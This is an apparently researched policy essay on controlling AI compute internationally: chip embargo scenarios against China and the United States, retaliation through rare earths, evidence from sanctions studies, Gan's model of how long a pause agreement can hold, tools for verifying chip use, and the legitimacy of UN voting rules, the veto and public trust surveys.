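- About 9 per cent of chips fail each year. This is the annual rate implied by the processor and memory faults that Meta recorded while training a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. It is probably too high, because engineers can often get a faulty chip working again.
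- Without an embargo, each country's stock would grow 3.3 times a year, the world rate since 2022.

| H100-equivalents | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 million | 12 million |
| Share needed for one run of 10^26 operations in ninety days | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| After a year with no new chips | 1.8 million | 11 million |
| After a year of growth at the world rate | 6.6 million | 40 million |

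Under the embargo, each country would keep nearly all the computing power it already had but lose most of what it would otherwise have gained. The table overstates China's loss because existing controls have already made its compute grow more slowly than the world's.

### China as the target

If the United States took part, China would immediately lose legal access to the foreign chips and equipment it can still buy. Smuggling would continue at first but shrink if suppliers tracked their sales better.

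Huawei would keep producing chips. If world compute grew 3.3 times in a year, Nvidia supplied 60 per cent of the new chips, and Huawei produced 4 per cent as much as Nvidia, Huawei's output would raise China's stock from 2 million to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the first year. Any output from other Chinese chipmakers would add to that.

The least certain part of this estimate is how long Chinese factories would run well without foreign servicing. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts. A reasonable guess is that the factories hold enough parts for six months to a year, and would then keep some machines working using parts from the rest.

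China could still train large models on its own hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equal to about 81,000 H100s. At the assumed speed, that site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or ten if poor software halved that speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

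Replacing the foreign suppliers would take much longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, and that people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for producing working chips. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. China may need less time because it can learn from ASML's work, but large-scale production still seems likely to take five to ten years.

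### The United States as the target

If Taiwan and South Korea stopped selling to the United States, American companies would run out of finished chips and memory, probably within months. They would then depend mainly on factories in the United States. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, and the US government could try to keep that factory running. But Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging, and Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, has made most of its supply in Taiwan and Japan. If the Netherlands and Japan also stopped servicing equipment, output at the American factories would gradually fall.

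The controls would have little effect on the company in Texas at first. Its unlicensed run of 3 × 10^26 operations needs about 96,000 H100-equivalents for ninety days, less than 1 per cent of the American stock. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, could finish the same run in about eight days if all its chips worked on it together. The Horinger site has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI.

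Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests another source of supply. The leading American developers could rent chips that other companies now use for other purposes, and the government could order those companies to give the developers priority. The developers might therefore keep growing for a year or more while the rest of the American economy ran short of chips.

TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and took more than four years to begin mass production there, even with its own engineers and the best allied equipment. Without that help, the United States would probably need at least five years to replace most of what it had lost.

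The American government could also badly damage the suppliers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American machines and software, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. If Washington withheld these, world production of advanced chips would fall within months, including chips for the coalition's own hospitals, cars and phones. Frontier AI would slow everywhere, which some supporters of a coalition would welcome, but few governments could endure the shortage for long.

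### How a target could hit back

China has shown that retaliation can reverse an export control. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and in some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, Ford closed a Chicago car factory for several days because it lacked magnets.

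In October 2025 China announced much wider rules, which would have covered some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

China has used similar pressure on a middle power. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. The Netherlands would face the same kind of pressure if it stopped servicing lithography machines in China, so a coalition would need to stockpile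 rare earths and basic chips first.

China would also suffer from a long conflict over chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy. The institute used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. This method cannot predict how much hardship a government will accept.

### What studies of sanctions find

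In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged 34 per cent of 204 sanctions episodes since the First World War at least partly successful. Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in.

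Thomas Biersteker and colleagues found in a 2016 book that targeted sanctions imposed by the UN since the early 1990s changed the target's behaviour in about 10 per cent of episodes and limited what it could do in about 28 per cent. The second result is more relevant to chips, because an embargo can slow a training programme even if the government never agrees to a licence.

The two teams defined success differently, so the gap between 10 per cent and 34 per cent does not show that UN backing makes sanctions less effective. The UN also often acts against governments and armed groups already fighting a war, which are among the hardest to influence. A country acting alone can choose an easier target, such as a trading partner that depends on it, and ask for something small. Many datasets also leave out threats that succeed before anyone imposes sanctions.

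Studies that compare coalitions give the UN's supporters better evidence. Daniel Drezner found in 2000 that coalitions tend to weaken as members resume trade, and that an international organisation's support helps hold them together. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found in 2009, using a larger dataset, that sanctions by several countries succeed more often than sanctions by one. A treaty body or a General Assembly recommendation might therefore make a chip embargo last longer.

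The odds that controls would work against the United States or China can't be estimated from these studies. The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. The closest large case is the Western sanctions on Russia since 2022, which have raised the cost of its war without ending it.

### How suppliers could lose their leverage

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, starts from the institute's draft treaty and lists fifteen ways such a plan could fail. He thinks five would be almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train such a model, but could run copies on a few. The largest openly available models take up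 only about a terabyte, and nobody can yet prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment away from countries that would not accept inspection, because new chips are much easier to track while a few factories make almost all of them. A coalition of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do much of this, but it could not collect the chips already in American and Chinese data centres or stop research there. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough to manage a few countries that refuse to cooperate, but the United States and China hold more than 80 per cent of the world's compute.

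An embargo could also destroy the advantage it depends on. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because the rival develops its own technology faster. China is already trying to develop its own technology, and an embargo on the United States would give American companies a reason to do the same. A coalition could probably use its full leverage only once, so it would make more sense to save it for a clear emergency or to offer continued supplies in return for safety checks.

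### The 6.89-month window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a different situation, in which two rival countries agree to pause frontier development and each worries that the other will secretly continue. A follower that starts six months behind would need twelve months to catch up if it cheated while the leader paused, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

The critical window is the shortest time a country can have to respond to cheating if the agreement is to hold. Gan calculates it in three steps:

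1. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the monthly rate at which monitoring would detect it, multiplied by the months available to respond, reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
2. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring costs 27 for each unit of the detection rate. Neither country will therefore pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month.
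3. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum rate gives 6.89 months.

In the model, compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheating follower could catch up. After a year, it would need 8.61 months to catch up, and after 18.9 months it would need 6.89. From then on, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

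Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, not estimates from evidence, so 6.89 months is not a forecast for the United States and China. He also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that the leader's window stays at twelve months. The result depends heavily on how far apart the rivals are. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but remained six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start at the same monitoring cost.

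The model does not include a coalition, so it cannot show whether an embargo would lead either country to negotiate. In the model, the critical window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so the agreement could last longer if outside suppliers froze deliveries to both countries during a pause and neither could make many chips itself. Penalties for racing could also help. If they lowered the value of an open race from 1.0 to 0.8, Gan's formulas would give a critical window of about 5.5 months.

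A coalition that restricted chips for China alone would gain less. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time only from 12 to 13.3 months, because most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. Halving the flow of those ideas raises it to 14.9 months. Better security in American laboratories might therefore delay China longer than tighter chip controls would, but a coalition could not provide it without American cooperation.

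### Which checks work from outside

A coalition would also need to know what the refusing country was doing with its chips. Ansari rates twenty tools by how ready they are for use. Cloud companies' records, electricity monitoring, customs analysis and physical inspection are available now. Meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches need more research. According to one estimate he cites, chip meters would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

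Several of the available tools work only with the host government's help. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to fool it. If Washington or Beijing refused access, the coalition would have only outside evidence, such as customs records, satellite images and the heat from large buildings, which cannot show what the chips are doing.

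The most promising addition is the timed signal that Belfield suggests for locating chips. A server times a chip's reply, which cannot travel faster than light, so the chip cannot appear closer to the server than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Taiwan could refuse to make AI chips without this feature, but Nvidia would have to add it to the design, and the US government could forbid this.

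## Who is entitled to decide?

If Taiwan refused to make AI chips without a location signal, it would set a rule for every country that buys them, though the people in those countries don't elect Taiwan's government. Most controls on compute have the same problem, however lawful or effective they are, because a few governments make decisions that affect billions of people elsewhere.

### Three standards of legitimacy

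Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the EU, argued that people might accept a decision because they took part in making it or because it solves their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, added that they might also accept it because the procedure was fair, open and accountable. In governing compute, solving people's problems mainly means protecting them from dangerous AI systems.

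Governments appealed to several of these standards in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its AI science panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for the "fair inclusion of developing countries". Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee's links to Russian state institutions, including a bank, might create a conflict of interest. It was too early to judge whether the panel would improve safety.

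The standards can conflict. Suppose an agency learns that the company in Texas has started its unlicensed training run, which takes ninety days. A fair procedure would let the US government reply before the agency acted. But if the agency allowed ninety days for a reply, as the OPCW did when it told Syria to declare its weapons, the company could finish the run first. Consulting every UN member would take even longer. The two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty could act much faster if the US and China agreed, but Brazilians and Nigerians would have to trust those two governments to protect them.

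A sensible compromise would treat lasting rules and emergency orders differently. All members could vote on the FLOP threshold, while a small committee could halt a training run for up to thirty days. MIRI sets the same limit on emergency changes by the director of its proposed agency. The committee would publish its reasons, and its order would lapse unless the full membership renewed it.

### How many people each body represents

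Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with 1.46 billion. If all 193 members vote, 129 make a two-thirds majority. On the UN's population figures for 2025, the 129 smallest members, from Tuvalu up to Chile, have about 720 million people, or 8.7 per cent of the world's 8.23 billion, yet they could outvote the other 64.

Blocking a two-thirds majority takes 65 votes. The 65 smallest members have about 78 million people between them, fewer than Germany.

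| Body | Share of humanity in all its members | Smallest share that can approve | Smallest share that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, two-thirds vote with everyone voting | Over 99% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| The Security Council's permanent members | 24.8% | 24.8% if all five vote in favour; four more votes needed | 0.8% (France) |
| G7, by consensus | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.5% (Canada) |
| EU governments, voting on a law | 5.5% | 3.6% | 0.5% (the 13 smallest members) |

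China has more than two thirds of the permanent members' combined population. The other four have 7.6 per cent of the world's people. The whole Council, including the ten elected members serving in 2026, has about 31 per cent. India, the world's most populous country, is not among them.

Abstentions can make the Assembly's majority even less representative. If 90 states voted in favour, 45 voted against and 58 abstained, the 90 could represent as little as 2.7 per cent of humanity.

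These are extreme cases, because small states rarely all vote against large ones. In practice, the mismatch between votes and population can also go in the other direction. China, India, Brazil and Russia, which together have 39 per cent of the world's people, supported the Russian draft on AI governance in November, yet it won only 58 per cent of the votes cast.

Population is also an imperfect measure of consent. Counting 1.4 billion people behind China's vote assumes that their government speaks for them, although they cannot vote it out. Counting by population also adds Americans who want licensing to the total against it, because their government rejects it.

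### What weighted voting would change

Giving each state votes in proportion to its population would solve the problem of tiny majorities, but India and China, which together have 35 per cent of the world's people, could block any decision that needed two thirds. Weighting votes by compute would be worse. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of recent AI compute is in the United States, which would be enough for the US government to pass any rule by itself.

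A double majority could require support from two thirds of the states voting and from states that together have at least half the world's population. The 129 smallest countries could then no longer decide for everyone else. No single country could block a rule, although the seven most populous could do so together. A rule could pass without the United States and China, but it would need the support of countries with almost two thirds of the remaining world population.

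The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals uses a double majority based on interests rather than population. The original 1987 text let two thirds of the members voting tighten the limits if they accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers a great deal of power. In 1990 the members replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so neither group could impose new limits on the other.

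A compute treaty could divide its members into states with large amounts of compute or an advanced chip industry, and states with neither. If the first group had fifteen members and the second had forty-five, and all of them voted, a new threshold would need forty votes, including at least eight from the first group and twenty-three from the second. Eight states from the first group could block it, as could twenty-one from the second, but the United States and China could not do so by themselves.

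This rule seems the fairest, because each group has something different to lose. But an outvoted superpower could still leave the treaty. In practice, Montreal's members have adjusted their limits by consensus, and the possibility of a vote mainly gives them a reason to compromise.

### The claim that controls would preserve inequality

The Group of 77 includes more than 130 UN members, enough to pass almost anything in the General Assembly if they all agreed. In its statements on AI, the group asks for a share in making the rules as well as access to the technology. When the Assembly set up the science panel in August 2025, Iraq said on the group's behalf that members had been flexible in the talks but had not given up their core priorities, according to the United Nations. Iraq named sovereignty, equity and transparency as principles, and asked for help in building expertise.

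Neither that statement nor Uruguay's mentions limits on training runs or chip sales, but the group's concern clearly applies to such limits. If the chip-owning states wrote them, they could keep their existing models and data centres while making it harder for others to catch up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly favoured states that already had the technology, by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. India, which tested its first in 1974, has called the result "nuclear apartheid".

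*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions, groups of data centres whose computing power customers can rent, in only 39 countries. Thirty of these countries had regions offering the processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 of those regions, and all other countries had 52. Many governments therefore cannot train their own models and depend on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and adapt. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting these models without providing an alternative would push users towards foreign cloud companies or unmonitored systems.

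He still supports controls, and would prefer to build them into chips as meters or renewable licences. But he warns that without new institutions, poorer countries could end up with verification equipment they "can use but cannot govern". A hospital in Kenya might buy a chip that Washington could switch off, and the Kenyan government would have no say in when.

This claim is stronger against some controls than others. Requiring a licence for runs above 10^26 operations would barely affect a country with no data centre capable of such a run. But an export rule could affect that country immediately if foreign officials refused to approve a data centre it wanted to build.

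Supporters of controls reply that unrestrained development endangers poorer countries too. A pandemic started with AI's help could do the most damage where hospitals are weakest, and a government without its own AI experts would struggle to respond to a cyberattack on its power grid. Poorer countries have asked for limits on richer ones before. Small island states, for example, have pressed for deep cuts in greenhouse gases, which come mostly from other countries.

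The reply is right about the danger, but it doesn't settle who should write the limits. A country can want frontier training controlled and still object to a chip embargo it had no part in designing. China speaks alongside the Group of 77 but holds more AI compute than any country except the United States, so giving China a seat would do little for a country like Malawi.

The proposed remedies concern access, seats and money. On access, a treaty could reserve 1 per cent of the world's AI compute for countries that have little. The world has about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the reserve would be 171,000, enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, though most countries would benefit more from running and adapting existing models. At the 2025 price implied by MIRI's figures, the chips alone would cost about $5.3 billion. The fund that helps developing countries comply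 with the Montreal Protocol has a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, so donors would have to give far more than they do for ozone protection.

That fund is a better guide to how seats should be divided. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and a decision needs a majority in each group as well as two thirds of the overall vote. Gomes would also let regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and the South American trade bloc Mercosur check compliance and settle disputes. Groups of smaller countries could share technical staff, and development banks could pay for trials of the new chips in public health, farming and education.

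Chips could also be designed so that no single government can shut them down. Each of, say, eight regional authorities would hold a cryptographic key, and a chip would shut down only if five of them signed the order. Gomes adds public logs of every order, rules that expire unless members renew them, and a formal role for civil society groups. Shared keys address his warning most directly of these remedies, because they would give poorer countries some control over the equipment itself. But they would need to be secure enough that neither the manufacturer nor its government could bypass them, and nobody has yet demonstrated that security at scale.

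### For and against the veto

The governments that designed the Security Council had seen its predecessor, the League of Nations, operate without some of the great powers. The US Senate had kept the United States out, and other great powers left in the 1930s. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a veto for the permanent members. According to Security Council Report, the sponsoring governments then told the San Francisco conference that they could not be expected to act on "a decision in which they had not concurred". When smaller states objected, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them what defeating the veto would mean.

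The veto's defenders argue that it keeps powerful states inside the system, and no permanent member has left the UN. They also argue that it stops a majority from ordering something it cannot enforce. In February 1933 the League of Nations Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's claims in Manchuria. The one opposing vote was Japan's, and the League's rules did not count it. Japan walked out, announced its withdrawal a month later and kept Manchuria. If the Council could order the United States to close the data centre in Texas over its objection, the other members would have to back down or try to coerce a nuclear power.

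Russia also defends the veto by arguing that the threat of one makes Council members compromise. This may be true of some negotiations, but by the end of 2025 permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them and the United States 94. Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989.

The enforcement argument justifies a veto over coercion much better than a veto over information. Russia used its veto to end the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, although nobody had asked it to send troops or close a factory. A panel that counted chips would not risk a war between great powers either.

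The argument also does little to justify the current choice of permanent members. Britain and France could not stop other countries from enforcing a chip embargo, whereas Taiwan and the Netherlands could ruin one by refusing to take part. A veto based on practical power over compute would belong to different states, and those states would change as factories moved.

The more basic objection is that the veto lets a state judge its own case. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for full compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment against it in the case brought by Nicaragua. It could also veto a draft finding that it had failed to control an American AI company. Ecuador has argued that vetoing a draft supported by all ten elected members also defies the wider UN membership, which chose them.

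Article 27(3) of the Charter offers a partial remedy, because it requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Members often obeyed this rule at first. Security Council Report notes eight such abstentions between 1946 and 1951, three of them by Britain. One scholar counted sixteen failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990, and members have rarely obeyed the rule since 1960. But governments called for full adherence to it in the 2024 Pact for the Future, a UN summit agreement, and nine speakers demanded this again in a Council debate in November 2025.

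Suppose Australia brought the breach of its health data portal to the Council, and a draft recommended that the two governments let independent experts examine the OpenAI agent involved. If the Council treated this as a dispute between Australia and the United States, the United States would have to abstain. The United States would probably argue that the breach was only a "situation", a broader term in the Charter that some lawyers think falls outside the abstention rule. The Assembly could propose a definition of a dispute or ask the Court for one. Even if the United States had to abstain, Russia or China could veto the draft. The abstention rule would not apply to the licensing draft, because that would be a binding measure under Chapter VII.

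Permanent members could also promise not to veto investigations of serious AI accidents. Britain and France have signed a similar code of conduct, which commits them not to vote against credible draft resolutions to stop mass atrocities. The United States, China and Russia have not signed it, and they are the members most likely to veto a compute resolution.

### What surveys show

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, not at all or not sure. It surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, between January and April 2025 according to IT-Online, and 3,605 Americans in March.

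Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 per cent of people had some or a lot of trust in the EU to regulate the use of AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The median for people's own country was 55 per cent (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

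| Country surveyed | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the United States | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |

The EU's median is good, but trust in it varies widely between countries, with Nigerians trusting it far more than Brazilians do. The answers also depend partly on people's opinions of the EU as a whole, not just of its AI law. The survey did not ask about the UN and did not include China.

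Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to asking where authority should lie. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules applied at the "national level" or the "international level". Respondents first read that countries would set national rules separately, while many countries would agree on international ones.

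Making a proposal international raised its chance of being chosen by 2.9 percentage points, while making it about safety raised that chance by 12.5 points, so people cared much more about the purpose of the rules than about who set them. The preference for international rules was strongest in South Africa (7.0 points), India (5.4) and Brazil (4.6), which suggests that people in these countries do not see international control as simply a rich-country project. It was weakest in the two countries that could do most to prevent international control. The effect was close to zero in the United States, and people in China preferred national rules by 4.0 points.

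The experiment was about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not limits on training. Only 61 per cent of people in its online samples passed a rather demanding attention check, though their results were much the same as those of the full samples.

Older surveys did ask about particular institutions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which Americans had only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and mixed bodies to manage AI. In 2019, Zhang and other colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest and low trust in national militaries. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT and before most people had heard of compute controls.

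No recent survey appears to have asked the public or experts to choose between the Security Council, the General Assembly, a treaty agency, a supplier club and a US–China council. A useful survey would also need to specify each body's powers, because people might trust the UN to study AI but not to shut down a data centre in their own country.
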